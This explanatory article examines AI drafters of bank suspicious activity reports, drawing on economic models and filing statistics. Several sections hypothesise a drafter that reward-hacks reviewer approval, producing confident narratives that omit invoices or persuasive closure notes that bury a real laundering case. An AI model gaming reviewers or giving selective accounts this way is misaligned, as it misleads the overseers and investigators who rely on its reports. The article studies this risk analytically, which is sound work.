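# AI-drafted suspicious activity reports: satisfying reviewers versus catching wrongdoing

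## How suspicious activity reports are written, checked and used

A suspicious activity report (SAR) is a confidential report that a bank or other financial institution files when it suspects a crime. Some countries call it a "suspicious transaction report" or "suspicious matter report". It goes to the country's financial intelligence unit, which passes such reports to investigators. This unit is AUSTRAC in Australia and the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) in the United States. US institutions filed 4.8 million SARs in fiscal 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), up from 4.3 million in 2022.

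Suspicious activity reports are slow to write, and banks have begun to give part of the work to AI drafters. An AI drafter is a language model, or a system built on one, that writes a report, or the reason for not filing one, for someone to approve. The people who approve the text see a lot of paperwork but very little of what the customer was actually doing. An AI drafter whose work is judged this way might get better at spotting crime, or it might only get better at writing text that gets approved. Which happens depends on who checks what, so this section follows one case through the US process.

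### From the alert to the decision

Marlow Flooring is an invented two-person firm that lays tiles. The owner told the bank to expect about $20,000 a month, mostly by card and cheque. In May and June the firm makes 22 cash deposits at four branches, each between $8,000 and $9,700, totalling $196,000. Within two days of each deposit, it wires most of the money to a building-materials exporter in Portugal. Marlow may be moving drug money abroad using false invoices for tiles, or a flood may have ruined many floors nearby, leaving the firm with many customers who pay in cash and a lot of tile to buy.

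On 1 July the bank's monitoring software produces an alert, a signal that an account or transaction needs examination. The software has only amounts, dates, places and the customer's profile. It flags Marlow because the deposits are just under $10,000, and a bank must file a separate report on any cash transaction above that amount. Splitting up cash to avoid that report, known as structuring, is illegal. But FinCEN (2025) told banks, in FAQs issued jointly with the bank regulators, that deposits near $10,000 do not by themselves require a SAR. The bank needs some reason to suspect that the customer meant to evade the reporting rule.

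An investigator at the bank can now check the deposits against the ledger, compare them with what the owner said when opening the account, and search the news. The bank can also ask the owner what the money is for. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026) lists this among the questions a bank may normally ask a customer, provided that nobody reveals the existence of a SAR. The investigator cannot see the flooded kitchens or the exporter's warehouse. Another bank may have some of the missing information, and US law lets banks share it voluntarily, but only about 65,000 of the 4.8 million SARs in fiscal 2025 mentioned such sharing.

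Banks have no duty to confirm the crime underlying a SAR, which is a job for law enforcement, according to *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*. This is the main text on SARs in the manual that US bank examiners use, which comes from the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC). BSA stands for the Bank Secrecy Act, the 1970 law behind the system.

The findings go to a decision maker, either one person or a committee. *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, the federal rule published online in the eCFR, requires a bank to file if a transaction involves at least $5,000 and the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime, that the customer designed the transaction to evade the reporting rules, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is out of character and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation.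 Much of the Marlow case depends on whether the flood story is a reasonable explanation, which the decision maker judges largely from the investigator's summary.

The bank must file within 30 calendar days of first detecting facts that may justify a SAR. If it has no suspect by then, it may take up to 60 days in total. If the matter is urgent, such as an ongoing laundering scheme, it must also telephone law enforcement immediately. Under FFIEC guidance, the clock starts once the bank has reviewed the activity and determined that it is suspicious, not when the alert is raised, so there is no deadline if the bank never makes that determination. The guidance asks only that the review take a reasonable time. If Marlow's investigator decides on 18 July that the activity is suspicious, the report is due by 17 August.

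### The narrative and the closure note

A suspicious activity report (SAR) has many fields for names, amounts and codes, and one free-text part, the narrative, which explains what happened and why it is suspicious. FFIEC guidance on SAR quality lists five essential elements (who, what, when, where and why) and adds that the narrative should cover how.

| Element | What the narrative should give | For Marlow |
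|---|---|---|
| Who | The suspect's occupation, position and business, beyond the form's own fields | The owner, the firm and its stated trade |
| What | The instruments used, and the source and destination of the money | Cash deposits, then wires to an exporter |
| When | The date the bank first noticed, the duration, and individual dates and amounts where possible | 22 dated deposits in May and June |
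| Where | The place, and any foreign country involved | Four branches; Portugal |
| Why | Why the activity is unusual for this customer, compared with similar ones | Nearly five times the expected monthly income, all in cash |
| How | The method, step by step | Deposits below $10,000, wired out within two days |

FinCEN's filing instructions (2026) contain a longer checklist. The writer should state whether the transactions went through or were only attempted, who benefited, and whether the episode is isolated. The writer should also record any explanation the customer gave, to whom and when, so a narrative about Marlow should mention the flood. Bank statements and invoices stay at the bank, which must keep them for five years and hand them to the authorities on request. FinCEN accepts only a spreadsheet of transactions as an attachment.

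Anyone can check from the text alone that most of these items are present, but it is harder to tell whether the "why" is correct. Maisha Horton, a senior agent in the criminal investigation arm of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), told the law firm Adams & Reese in *SAR Quality Over Quantity* that reports that "tell a story" have the most impact, while a complete form with a bare conclusion such as "suspected money laundering" does little for investigators. Investigators reasonably want such a story, but a language model can write one fluently whether or not it is right.

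If the bank decides against filing, the investigator may write a closure note, the written reason for closing an alert without a SAR. In its 2025 answers, FinCEN states that no rule requires a note and that a short statement is enough in most cases where a bank chooses to write one. Under the older text of the FFIEC manual, banks should still document these decisions, but a notice at the top now refers examiners to the newer answers. King & Spalding's *FinCEN Relaxes Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements via Four New FAQs* advises banks not to stop writing notes entirely, particularly in complex cases. The record of a closed case may therefore be several pages long or two sentences long, or there may be no record.

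### Who can check what

A reviewer at the bank, who may be a person or another model, approves the draft. The reviewer can confirm that the deposits add up to $196,000 and that all six elements are present, but would have to redo part of the investigation to discover that the investigator missed a second account or garbled the owner's explanation. The bank then files the report electronically. FinCEN's system rejects a report if certain critical fields are blank, but this check does not evaluate the content.

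Examiners, the supervisor's officials who inspect a bank's anti-money-laundering work, review the process later. Under the FFIEC manual, they follow an alert through the whole process and then sample both SARs and decisions not to file. They check whether each decision was supported and reasonable, whether the documentation is adequate, and whether the bank filed on time. They also pick customer accounts, read two to three months of statements, and look for unusual activity that the bank's systems missed. An examination could therefore, in principle, catch a wrongly closed case.

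However, the examiner's review covers only a sample and relies on the same bank records the investigator used. FFIEC also tells examiners to focus on whether the bank has an effective decision process, and not to criticise a failure to file where the bank followed that process, unless the failure is significant or shows bad faith. According to *With Precautions, AI Can Help With Suspicious Activity Filings*, a 2024 Law360 article by lawyers, regulators commonly fault banks for narratives that lack the who, what, when, where and why, reports that leave out connected parties, and late filing caused by backlogs. An examiner can spot the missing narrative elements and the late filing without knowing anything about the customer.

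Police and other investigators are the first people in the chain who can find out which story about Marlow is true, because they can interview the householders and get records from other banks. Authorised users searched FinCEN's database 63.9 million times in fiscal 2025, and the IRS takes part in SAR review teams in 94 federal judicial districts, which meet regularly to pick out reports worth pursuing. According to FinCEN, 11.7% of the investigations that the IRS's criminal arm opened that year originated in a Bank Secrecy Act filing, and 89.3% of those began with a SAR, or about one in ten of all the investigations it opened. These figures don't show what share of SARs led to an investigation, which a bank would need to know to judge its own filing.

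### Why the bank seldom hears back

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) that law enforcement agencies largely do not record how they use the reports or what the reports contributed to a case. FinCEN therefore cannot give banks comprehensive feedback. Congress had ordered the Justice Department to compile yearly figures, including how often reports contributed to arrests and convictions, but none of the agencies the department contacted for its first edition supplied them. The department has since acted on GAO's recommendations, and its second edition contained more statistics.

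Marlow's bank would still learn nothing about Marlow from national statistics. Industry associations told GAO in 2019 that banks wanted feedback on their own reports, and GAO found that efforts to provide it were irregular. The FinCEN Exchange programme brings banks and police together in what FinCEN describes as a critical feedback loop, but its 2025 sessions covered general subjects such as fentanyl, cartels and fraud. Otherwise, a bank gets only hints, such as a grand jury subpoena or an agency's written request to keep an account open. These show that someone is interested, but they don't establish guilt. Hearing nothing is even less informative, because the report may be useless, unread, or part of an investigation that will stay secret for years.

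Outside researchers cannot measure the accuracy of SARs, because SARs are secret by law. A bank may not disclose a SAR, or anything that would reveal that one exists, to anyone outside a short list of authorities, even under subpoena. Officials are under a similar ban. FinCEN reasonably argues that disclosure could warn suspects, deter banks from reporting and endanger the people who file. The ban does not stop a bank from discussing the dates and amounts of the underlying transactions with third parties. But researchers would also need to know which cases the bank reported and which it closed, and FFIEC treats even the non-existence of a SAR as confidential.

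### How approval becomes a reward

A bank that wants to improve an AI drafter needs a way to tell which drafts are good. Reviewers approve or reject every draft within days, whereas convictions come years later, if at all. Approval is therefore the natural candidate for a proxy reward, a measurable signal that people optimise a system for because the real goal is hard to measure.

If inspectors judge a school by its exam pass rate, the school can raise the rate by teaching better or by not entering its weakest pupils. The second method is reward hacking, which means raising the proxy reward without advancing the real goal, or at its expense. A language model can do this without anything like a plan. If reviewers approve confident-sounding drafts more often, any process that favours approved drafts will also favour confidence, even when it is unwarranted.

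Approval can shape an AI drafter in three ways. The most direct is training on grades or approvals. The model writes many drafts, a person or another model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring kinds of text more likely. Because training uses so many drafts, the model can adapt to habits of the grader that nobody at the bank has noticed.

Reusing approved text does not change the model itself. The system stores narratives that reviewers passed, along with their edits, and gives them to the model as examples for the next case. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) describes a drafting system of this kind. It stores past narratives and investigative outcomes, captures investigators' edits for use in later drafts, and uses an automatic checker to compare each new narrative with previously approved ones. The checker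 also compares amounts, dates and identities with the source data, so passing it is some evidence of accuracy. The stored outcomes would be more useful if they included what police found, but for the reasons above a bank will rarely know that.

The remaining route is selection, in which developers try several prompts or versions and keep the one that reviewers like, or a bank tests several products and buys the favourite. During development, Naik and colleagues scored drafts largely by their similarity to narratives that human investigators had written, and six investigators then rated the drafts for accuracy and time saved. These measures are reasonable, but a draft could do well on all of them even if the human investigators had misread the customer. Selecting among a handful of versions probably has a weaker effect than training, but it is the hardest route to avoid because every bank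 that picks a tool does it.

### Three ways to fail

Suppose approval and accuracy do come apart. Three different things can go wrong, and they leave different traces.

One problem is filing too many weak reports. Marlow's owner produces invoices and photographs of flooded kitchens, but the bank files anyway because filing draws fewer questions than closing the case. The result is a false positive, an innocent case reported as suspicious. Long before language models, human staff also filed reports to avoid blame for not filing, a practice called defensive filing. These reports do at least appear in FinCEN's totals.

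An AI drafter can also make a weak case look strong. The narrative about Marlow includes all six elements and every figure is correct, but it emphasizes "rapid movement of funds to a foreign jurisdiction" and leaves out the invoices. Once the narrative has left the bank, an investigator may waste weeks on it, but can also ask the bank for the supporting documents and find the invoices.

The third failure is closing a real case with a persuasive note. Suppose Marlow is laundering drug money, and the AI drafter writes that he is a tiling contractor, that his payments to a tile exporter fit the business, and that deposits near $10,000 are not enough to require a report. All three statements are true. The reviewer approves the note, and the bank fails to report a guilty customer, which is a false negative.

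A decision not to file is the hardest for outsiders to see. FinCEN receives nothing, so the case isn't counted in any total and doesn't appear in police searches. The filing deadline never starts. The bank's note on the decision may be two sentences long, and the law keeps secret even the fact that no report exists. Nobody outside the bank has reason to look unless an examiner happens to sample the account or police reach the firm through another investigation.

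## What economic theory predicts when only missed reports are punished

A bank that closes a laundering case risks a penalty if the crime later comes to light, while a bank that reports an innocent customer risks almost nothing. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, built the first formal model of this imbalance. In the model, heavy enough fines for missed reports lead a sensible bank to report everything, which makes its reports worthless. The model also includes the cost of producing a report, which an AI drafter lowers.

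### One transaction, one bank and one government

The bank wants to keep its own costs down. The government weighs the value of prosecuting launderers against what everybody spends on monitoring, reporting and investigating. They deal with a single transaction, in this order:

1. The transaction is laundering with probability α, and otherwise legitimate.
2. The bank chooses whether to monitor, at cost m. If it does, it receives a signal, either high (suspicious) or low.
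3. The bank chooses whether to report, at cost c. A bank that has not monitored cannot report.
4. The government sees only whether a report arrived. It then chooses how hard to investigate, which sets its chance of discovering the truth: I₁ with a report and I₀ without one.
5. If the government prosecutes laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank F.

The bank pays nothing for reporting a legitimate transaction. The signal is also noisy. It is right with probability δ, which is more than a half but less than one, so the bank is never certain. Bayes' rule gives the probability of laundering after each signal:

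- High signal: β₁ = αδ / [αδ + (1 − α)(1 − δ)]
- Low signal: β₀ = α(1 − δ) / [α(1 − δ) + (1 − α)δ]

Suppose that 1% of transactions are criminal and the signal is right 90% of the time. Out of 10,000 transactions, 100 are criminal, and 90 of those give a high signal. So do 990 of the 9,900 legitimate ones. A transaction with a high signal therefore has a 90 in 1,080 chance of being criminal, or about 8.3%. The other 8,920 transactions include 10 criminal ones, so the chance after a low signal is about 0.11%.

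If the bank reports only the high signals, the government knows where to look. If the bank reports all 10,000 transactions, each report has a 1% chance of being about a crime, which the government knew before the bank did any work. With these numbers, and Takáts's assumption that the cost of investigation rises steeply with thoroughness, selective reporting leads to about 7.5 times as many prosecutions as reporting everything. Reporting nothing would do as well as reporting everything, and would save the bank's costs. In the abstract of the published version (2011), Takáts wrote that "more reports can mean less information".

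If the fine is very low, the bank is better off paying it occasionally than monitoring. With a moderate fine, the bank monitors and reports only the high signals. If the fine exceeds a certain level, the bank reports the low signals too. Prosecutions therefore rise with the fine and then fall back to where they started. Takáts calls this an information Laffer curve, after the curve on which tax revenue falls once rates get too high.

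Counterintuitively, fines for missed reports should fall as the harm from laundering rises. A fine influences a bank only if the government finds unreported crimes. When laundering becomes more harmful, the government investigates more, so the same fine has a stronger effect. Takáts concluded that the higher fines under the Patriot Act of 2001 may have been a mistake.

### When a report costs $20 instead of $200

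Filing a report on a low-signal case costs the bank c. Not filing has an expected cost of β₀ × I₀ × F, where β₀ is the chance that the case is criminal, I₀ is the chance that the government finds out, and F is the fine. The bank therefore files when F is more than c / (β₀I₀).

The costs in this example are invented. Suppose a report takes $200 of staff time and the government discovers an unreported crime half the time. The bank then saves money by reporting a low-signal case only if the fine exceeds about $357,000. If an AI drafter cuts the cost of a report to $20, that threshold falls to about $36,000. With a fine of $100,000, the bank can expect to lose $56 on each low-signal case it leaves unreported and $4,167 on each high-signal case. It therefore files only the high-signal cases when a report costs $200 but files both kinds when a report costs $20, although it knows no more about its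 customers.

This condition matches the ceiling in Takáts's own paper, with one difference. The paper does not let anyone pick I₀ freely, because the government investigates in proportion to how likely a crime is. With these numbers, it would uncover less than 1.3% of unreported crimes, and the two thresholds would be above roughly $13.3 million and $1.33 million. The tenfold fall remains, since the threshold is proportional to the cost of a report. A figure of 50% makes more sense if crimes also surface through informants and other cases, which the model leaves out. (The 2006 version also has a slip in a later lemma, on the bank that reports everything: it prints δ where the derivation needs 1 − δ. The ceiling is unaffected.)

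The fine must also be high enough to make the bank look for suspicious activity at all. The table uses the paper's inequalities, again with invented costs and a 50% chance of discovery.

| Cost of investigating | Cost of reporting | Accuracy of the signal | Fines that lead to selective reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $200 | 90% | About $49,000 to $357,000 |
| $200 | $20 | 90% | None |
| $20 | $20 | 90% | About $4,900 to $36,000 |
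| $200 | $20 | 99% | About $40,000 to $392,000 |

In general, a fine can work only if m is at most c(1 − α)(2δ − 1)/(1 − δ), which is 7.92 times the cost of a report when the signal is right 90% of the time. This condition fails if only the writing gets cheaper, as in the second row. The bank then saves money by not investigating if the fine is below $44,000, and it reports everything if the fine is higher. If investigating gets cheaper too, some range of fines works again, but an old fine of $100,000 is far above that range.

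In the last row, the signal is right 99% of the time. A low signal then nearly rules out laundering, so the bank can safely close the case even though a report costs only $20. The model therefore gives no reason to oppose AI in this work generally. The danger is an AI system that makes reports cheaper without making the bank better at telling launderers from honest customers.

### Rewarding the writing and neglecting the investigation

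Whether an AI drafter gets better at investigating or only at writing depends partly on what its reviewers can measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies the same problem in people. Suppose a homeowner wants a builder to finish on time and take care over details, but can measure only the finishing date. If both tasks draw on the same limited attention, a builder offered a bonus for finishing on time gives the details less attention.

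In the most extreme version, an hour on either task is equally tiring for the builder. The builder then puts no effort into the details if there is any bonus for punctuality. If the house is worthless without the details, the homeowner does best to pay a fixed price with no bonus, even if the builder does not mind risk. This result depends on people being willing to do a certain amount of work without extra pay and to divide it as the employer asks.

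The more general result allows the tasks to help each other. The best reward for the measured task has the same sign as

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is how much extra work on one task makes further work on the other harder, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it. Suppose investigating is worth three times as much as writing, with B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 3. If C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5, the tasks compete and the answer is −0.5, so the employer should, if anything, discourage polished writing. If the ratio is −0.5, each task makes the other easier and the answer is 2.5, so rewarding the writing is a good idea.

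For a human investigator, writing and investigating clearly compete for time, since polishing the Marlow narrative leaves less time to check the exporter. An AI drafter writes so quickly that it may free the investigator to do more checking. But training can still favor writing over investigating, because the model is rewarded for making its drafts more convincing, and for looking for a second account only if the result shows in the text.

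Some of a drafter's checking is visible in the narrative. A drafter can't correctly list 22 dated deposits without consulting the ledger, so a reviewer who compares the dates with the bank's records also rewards that much investigation. But nobody can tell from the narrative whether the drafter made a serious effort to test the flood story.

Wang and Huang (2026) extend the multitask result to AI agents in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. In their model, the quality of a piece of work has many dimensions, and an evaluation covers only some of them. The agent acts as if an evaluated dimension had weight λr + (1 − λ)w and an unevaluated one had weight (1 − λ)w, where w is the dimension's true importance, r is its weight in the evaluation, and λ is how strongly the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. If λ is 0.8, an unevaluated dimension counts for a fifth of its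 true importance. Because the agent has a fixed amount of effort, it puts too little into the dimensions the evaluation misses.

Wang and Huang accept that the distortion is weaker when effort on an evaluated dimension also improves an unevaluated one, as with the ledger. They also prove that as an agent gains tools, evaluation covers a shrinking share of what matters unless spending on it grows about as fast as the square of the number of tools. This matters for a system that searches ledgers, news and company registers, because an error can arise in any combination of them. However, they go too far in claiming that a single overall score can control only one dimension of quality. A single score that tracked the true objective would reward every dimension correctly. Approval is a poor reward because the reviewer can't see everything that matters. An approve-or-reject verdict would be fine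 if it came from somebody who knew whether Marlow was laundering money.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest separating the jobs in such cases. One worker gets the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another gets the hard-to-measure tasks, with weak ones. A bank could train a drafting model on the quality of its text and leave the decision to file with an investigator who gets no reward for approvals. They admit that tasks cannot always be separated this cleanly. Even then, the drafter could leave out Marlow's invoices, and the reviewer would judge a different case from the one the investigator decided.

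### Lower fines, or a fee for every report

Takáts's simplest remedy for crying wolf is to reduce fines until the bank no longer gains by filing low-signal cases. A variant is a safe harbour, a period when supervisors promise not to fine a bank that has been reporting well. These measures help only if fines are high enough that the bank gains by filing such cases, and fines that are too low remove its reason to monitor.

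The other remedy is to charge the bank a fee for each report. Every weak report makes the others less useful, and the fee makes the bank pay for that damage. In the example with $200 investigations, $20 reports and a fine of $100,000, a fee of just over $36 is enough to stop the bank from reporting low-signal cases. A report then costs the bank more than the $56 it expects to lose by not reporting a low-signal case, but far less than the $4,167 it expects to lose by not reporting a high-signal one. The government could return the proceeds to the banking industry as a whole, since the fee only has to raise the cost of each additional report. Takáts expected technology to cut the cost of reporting and suggested introducing or raising fees in response.

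Making a case easier to close has a similar effect to charging a small fee for filing a report, because the bank weighs closing against filing. FinCEN's 2025 statement that closure notes are optional and can be short therefore pushes banks toward filing fewer reports, the direction Takáts recommended.

### Assumptions that an AI drafter may break

A bank in the model cannot report without monitoring, because the form requires details that only monitoring provides. An AI drafter can take many of those details from the alert and the customer's file, and produce a complete-looking narrative about a customer whom nobody has properly investigated. If that narrative is good enough to file, and investigating and reporting each cost $200, the bank never investigates, because it can report every customer for $200 each without doing so. A fine can now produce selective reporting only if investigating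 costs at most 0.79 times as much as a report, down from 7.92 times. The fee in the previous example rises from about $36 to about $260. A bank that openly worked this way would be failing in its duty to monitor, but a cursory look followed by a thorough narrative would be much harder to detect.

The model also leaves out closure notes. Takáts mentions that regulators punish banks for inadequate procedures, but makes the fine depend on whether the bank caught the crime. In practice, examiners look mainly at the decision process, and a persuasive note is evidence of a good process. Suppose good notes protect the bank from nine fines in ten. A $100,000 fine then deters only as much as a $10,000 fine would, and a bank that pays $200 to investigate and $20 to report is better off not investigating. The bank then reports too little, the opposite of crying wolf, and both of Takáts's remedies would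 make this worse. Cheaper drafting can therefore lead a bank to file too much or too little, depending on whether a report or a closure note gives better protection for the money.

Takáts's most important assumption may be that a report is only a yes or a no. In a real narrative, a bank could tell the government how strong its suspicion is. If banks honestly stated the probability of wrongdoing in every report, the government could sort 10,000 reports into 1,080 worth examining and 8,920 to leave alone, and reporting everything would cost little more than the filing and sorting. AI drafting could help, since an AI drafter can set out evidence on both sides of a case at almost no extra cost. The bank in Takáts's model has no reason to exaggerate, because filing protects it from the fine whatever the report contains. Pressure to exaggerate would come from inside the bank, if reviewers prefer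 confident drafts and the AI drafter adapts to that preference.

In that event, good narratives would stop distinguishing strong cases from weak ones. Something similar has happened to job applications on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short-term work. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) found that before language models were common, a well-tailored application predicted that the applicant would complete the job successfully. A one-standard-deviation improvement in tailoring raised an applicant's chance of being hired by as much as bidding $26 less. After language models became common, tailoring no longer predicted success. In the paper's simulation of a market where written applications carry no information, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

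In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) examined the same website before and after April 2023, when it gave some users a tool that writes cover letters. The correlation between tailoring a cover letter and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52%, and it fell most among experienced employers. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or job completion, so losing one signal did not obviously damage the market.

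Investigators who read suspicious activity reports might adapt in the same way, for instance by paying more attention to a bank's past record than to its prose. But the comparison is loose. Freelancers want to look good to win a job, while a bank mostly wants to avoid blame. Employers also find out fairly soon whether they hired the right person and can compare that with the letter, whereas an investigator who sets a report aside may never learn that it was about a real launderer.

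### The missing numbers

Theory can show the direction of the incentives but not their strength. The calculations above depend on the share of transactions that are criminal, the accuracy of the bank's judgement and the chance that an unreported crime comes to light, and nobody has good figures for any of these. The fine is also uncertain. Takáts cites penalties such as the $50 million that AmSouth Bank had to pay, but such a penalty covers a whole pattern of failures, so the bank must guess how much one more missed report would add. Wang and Huang leave testing their predictions to future work.

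A rise in the number of reports would not be conclusive either. In a rival model by Gao and colleagues (2022), banks under pressure to make profits become lax, which attracts criminals, and the banks then file more reports because there is more crime to report. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that inspections of Italian banks led to more reports, and not only to more low-quality ones.

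The bank in Takáts's model also jumps from reporting a tenth of its transactions to reporting all of them, because it sees only two signals. Real suspicion comes in many degrees, so cheaper drafting would probably lower the threshold for filing gradually. A tenfold fall in the cost of a report could produce many weak reports or hardly any, depending on how many cases lie just below the threshold.

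## What filing data show about defensive reporting

If fear of fines leads banks to report ever weaker cases, the number of reports should rise and their average quality should fall. US institutions did file about two and a half times as many original reports in 2025 as in 2014, but quality is much harder to check because US authorities publish no ratings of the reports they receive. Italy's financial intelligence unit rates each report, so the most direct test of the theory uses Italian data.

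### Why the same year has two totals

SAR filings rose from fiscal 2024 to 2025. The figures people often quote, 4.7 million for 2024 and 4.1 million for 2025, look like a steep fall, but they come from different counts.

The lower figure comes from FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Report Statistics (SAR Stats)*, a public online tool. *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), a summary by the accounting firm Forvis Mazars, gives 4.105 million for calendar 2025, up 8% from 2024. The higher figure comes from FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025); the equivalent for fiscal 2025 is 4.8 million. The US fiscal year starts in October, but this explains little of the gap.

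Most of the gap is follow-up reports. Jim Richards, a former head of financial crime compliance at Wells Fargo, told Simons (*SARs Report for 2024*, 2025) that the lower count covers only original reports. Including continuing, amended and corrected reports would add an estimated 20% to 22%. FinCEN's description of the tool is less explicit, but two years of data support his explanation.

| Year | SAR Stats (calendar year) | FinCEN's full count |
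|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,301,163 | 2,751,694 (calendar year) |
| 2022 | 3,616,450 | 4,367,197 (calendar year) |
| 2024 | 3,801,691 | About 4.7 million (fiscal year) |
| 2025 | About 4,105,000 | About 4.8 million (fiscal year) |

FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request; Renewal Without Change* (2024), a notice about paperwork costs, gives the full count for 2022, which is 21% higher than the SAR Stats figure in Thomson Reuters Institute's *Suspicious Activity Reports Surge* (2023). FinCEN's 2020 notice of the same title puts original reports at about 85% of all filings in 2019. The SAR Stats figure for that year is 84% of the full count.

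Suppose Marlow's bank files its first report on day 30 and the cash deposits continue. Under FinCEN's usual timetable, the bank files a follow-up by day 150 and another by day 270. Within a year, one suspicion adds three reports to the full count and one to SAR Stats. In October 2025, FinCEN told banks they do not have to follow this timetable. The full count could therefore fall even if banks report just as many new cases.

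The choice of count can also change whether filings appear to rise or fall. Original reports fell by about 8,000 between 2023 and 2024, while FinCEN's fiscal-year totals rose from 4.6 million to 4.7 million. SAR Stats is the better measure of new suspicions.

### How a few companies shape the total

Ten companies filed nearly half of all SARs in 2019, according to FinCEN. Six were banks and four were money services businesses, a category that includes money transmitters and cheque cashers. Fewer than 2% of the 12,148 filers sent 81% of the reports, while 56% of filers sent fewer than ten each.

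The ten largest filers' share of reports has since declined, from about 52% in fiscal 2022 to 48% in fiscal 2023 (FinCEN, *Year in Review for FY 2023*, 2024) and 45% in fiscal 2024. They still averaged more than 200,000 reports each in fiscal 2024. If those ten companies filed a fifth more and all others filed the same number, the national total would rise by 9%, more than it rose in 2025. A national trend may therefore reflect new monitoring software or a new policy at a few companies, and is very weak evidence about the typical small bank.

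Even before language models, a report's length was a poor measure of the work that went into it. FinCEN sampled reports from two of the largest filers that do not take deposits. In 94% of those with longer narratives, the extra length came from lists of transactions that the filer seemed to have tracked automatically. Only 6% seemed to have needed more analysis.

In the same notices, FinCEN estimates the cost of a report, which is one of the quantities in Takáts's model. It puts the average at 1.98 hours of work, or about $75 at 2019 labour costs, although it lacks the data to cost every step. An AI drafter could save at most $75 per report, on average, on the work FinCEN counted, but that work costs $327 million a year across all filers.

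### Why more reports need not mean more defensive ones

Richards told Butler (2026), in *More SARs, not better ones*, why banks file when in doubt: "You're not going to get in trouble from filing too much." He added that nobody ever had. He had earlier told Simons that every institution penalised over its SARs had either failed to file them or filed them late. This supports Takáts's assumption that banks are punished only for reporting too little. However, it is one experienced practitioner's account of US enforcement, not a systematic review of every order, and it does not show how many reports banks file because they fear punishment.

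The Thomson Reuters Institute looked for signs of defensive filing in the boxes that banks tick to describe suspicious activity. It chose three labels it considers common in defensive reports: no apparent lawful purpose, doubts about the source of funds, and activity out of pattern for the customer. Banks and other filers used these labels 936,741 times in 2019 and 1,808,954 times in 2022, an increase of 93%. Use of all labels together rose by 67%. The faster growth of these vague labels is what the theory of defensive filing predicts.

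The evidence is weak, though, because a vague label can be correct. A transaction with no apparent lawful purpose is one of the legal grounds for filing, and a bank that reported Marlow could reasonably tick all three boxes. One report can also carry several labels, so the totals do not show how many reports cited only vague grounds.

Crime has also changed. Reports of cheque fraud rose from about 350,000 in 2021 to 683,000 in 2022 and have stayed near that level. Simons attributes the increase mainly to gangs that steal cheques from the mail. A bank that loses money on a forged cheque has good evidence of a crime, so few of these reports are likely to be defensive. Thomson Reuters Institute found a similar rise in FBI figures for reported fraud, which do not depend on banks' decisions about SARs.

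Report counts can also fall when the underlying activity falls. FinCEN counted 29,266 reports linked to suspected human smuggling in 2024 and 11,018 in 2025, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). FinCEN linked the drop to a fall in illegal crossings at the southwest border. Money services businesses filed about 97% of these reports over three years, so the drop is weak evidence about banks. But it does count against the idea that filers report more every year regardless of what their customers do.

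In other cases, reports may rise because banks have become better at noticing a crime that is no more common than before. Reports of elder financial exploitation rose from 72,173 in 2021 to 160,394 in 2023. FinCEN had issued advisories on the subject, and banks that know the warning signs will find more cases. The spread of mobile banking during the pandemic also gave fraudsters new opportunities and banks more digital activity to monitor.

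Original reports rose by 44% between 2020 and 2022, before banks could have been using language models to draft them on any scale, and by only about 14% over the next three years. The largest recent jump therefore had other causes, though AI drafting may well add to the total in future.

### What Italian banks did after an inspection

Researchers testing for defensive filing need a change in the pressure on some banks and a measure of report quality that the banks do not control. Gara and colleagues had both in their study of 736 Italian banks in 2012 and 2013. Supervisors inspected 325 of the banks during that period, and Italy's financial intelligence unit rates every report from 0 to 5, using an algorithm and its analysts' judgement. The researchers counted a rating of 3 or more as high.

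The inspected banks filed an average of 22 reports a quarter before their inspection and 40 afterwards. Much of that increase might have happened anyway, since supervisors did not choose banks at random. The researchers therefore compared the change at each inspected bank with the change at uninspected banks over the same period, giving more weight to those similar in size, location and past reporting. This reduced the estimated effect to 3.6 extra reports a quarter, or 18%.

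| Reports per bank per quarter | Estimated effect of an inspection |
|---|---|
| All reports | +3.6 |
| Rated low by the intelligence unit | +1.6 |
| Rated high by the intelligence unit | +1.7 |
| Rated low by the bank itself | +0.5 |
| Rated high by the bank itself | +2.2 |

About half of the extra reports received a high rating, roughly the same proportion as before, whereas purely defensive filing would have added mainly low-rated reports. The estimated share of high-rated reports rose by 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Judging by the published p-value, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 9, so quality may have fallen slightly but did not collapse.

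The extra high-rated reports suggest that these banks had been missing serious cases or choosing not to report them. Supervisors seem to have found the right banks to pressure. Nearly all of the effect came from inspections that led to disciplinary action, ranging from a letter of reprimand to a fine. Inspections without disciplinary action had no clear effect.

Banks must also rate the risk of each report they file. After an inspection, the share they rated as high risk rose by about 7 percentage points, but the intelligence unit's ratings showed no such clear improvement. Gara and colleagues offer two explanations. The banks may have worked harder and sincerely believed that their new reports were more serious, or they may have changed little and wanted to appear more diligent. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. Even before AI drafting, then, banks under scrutiny rated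 their reports as more serious without clear confirmation from an outside rater.

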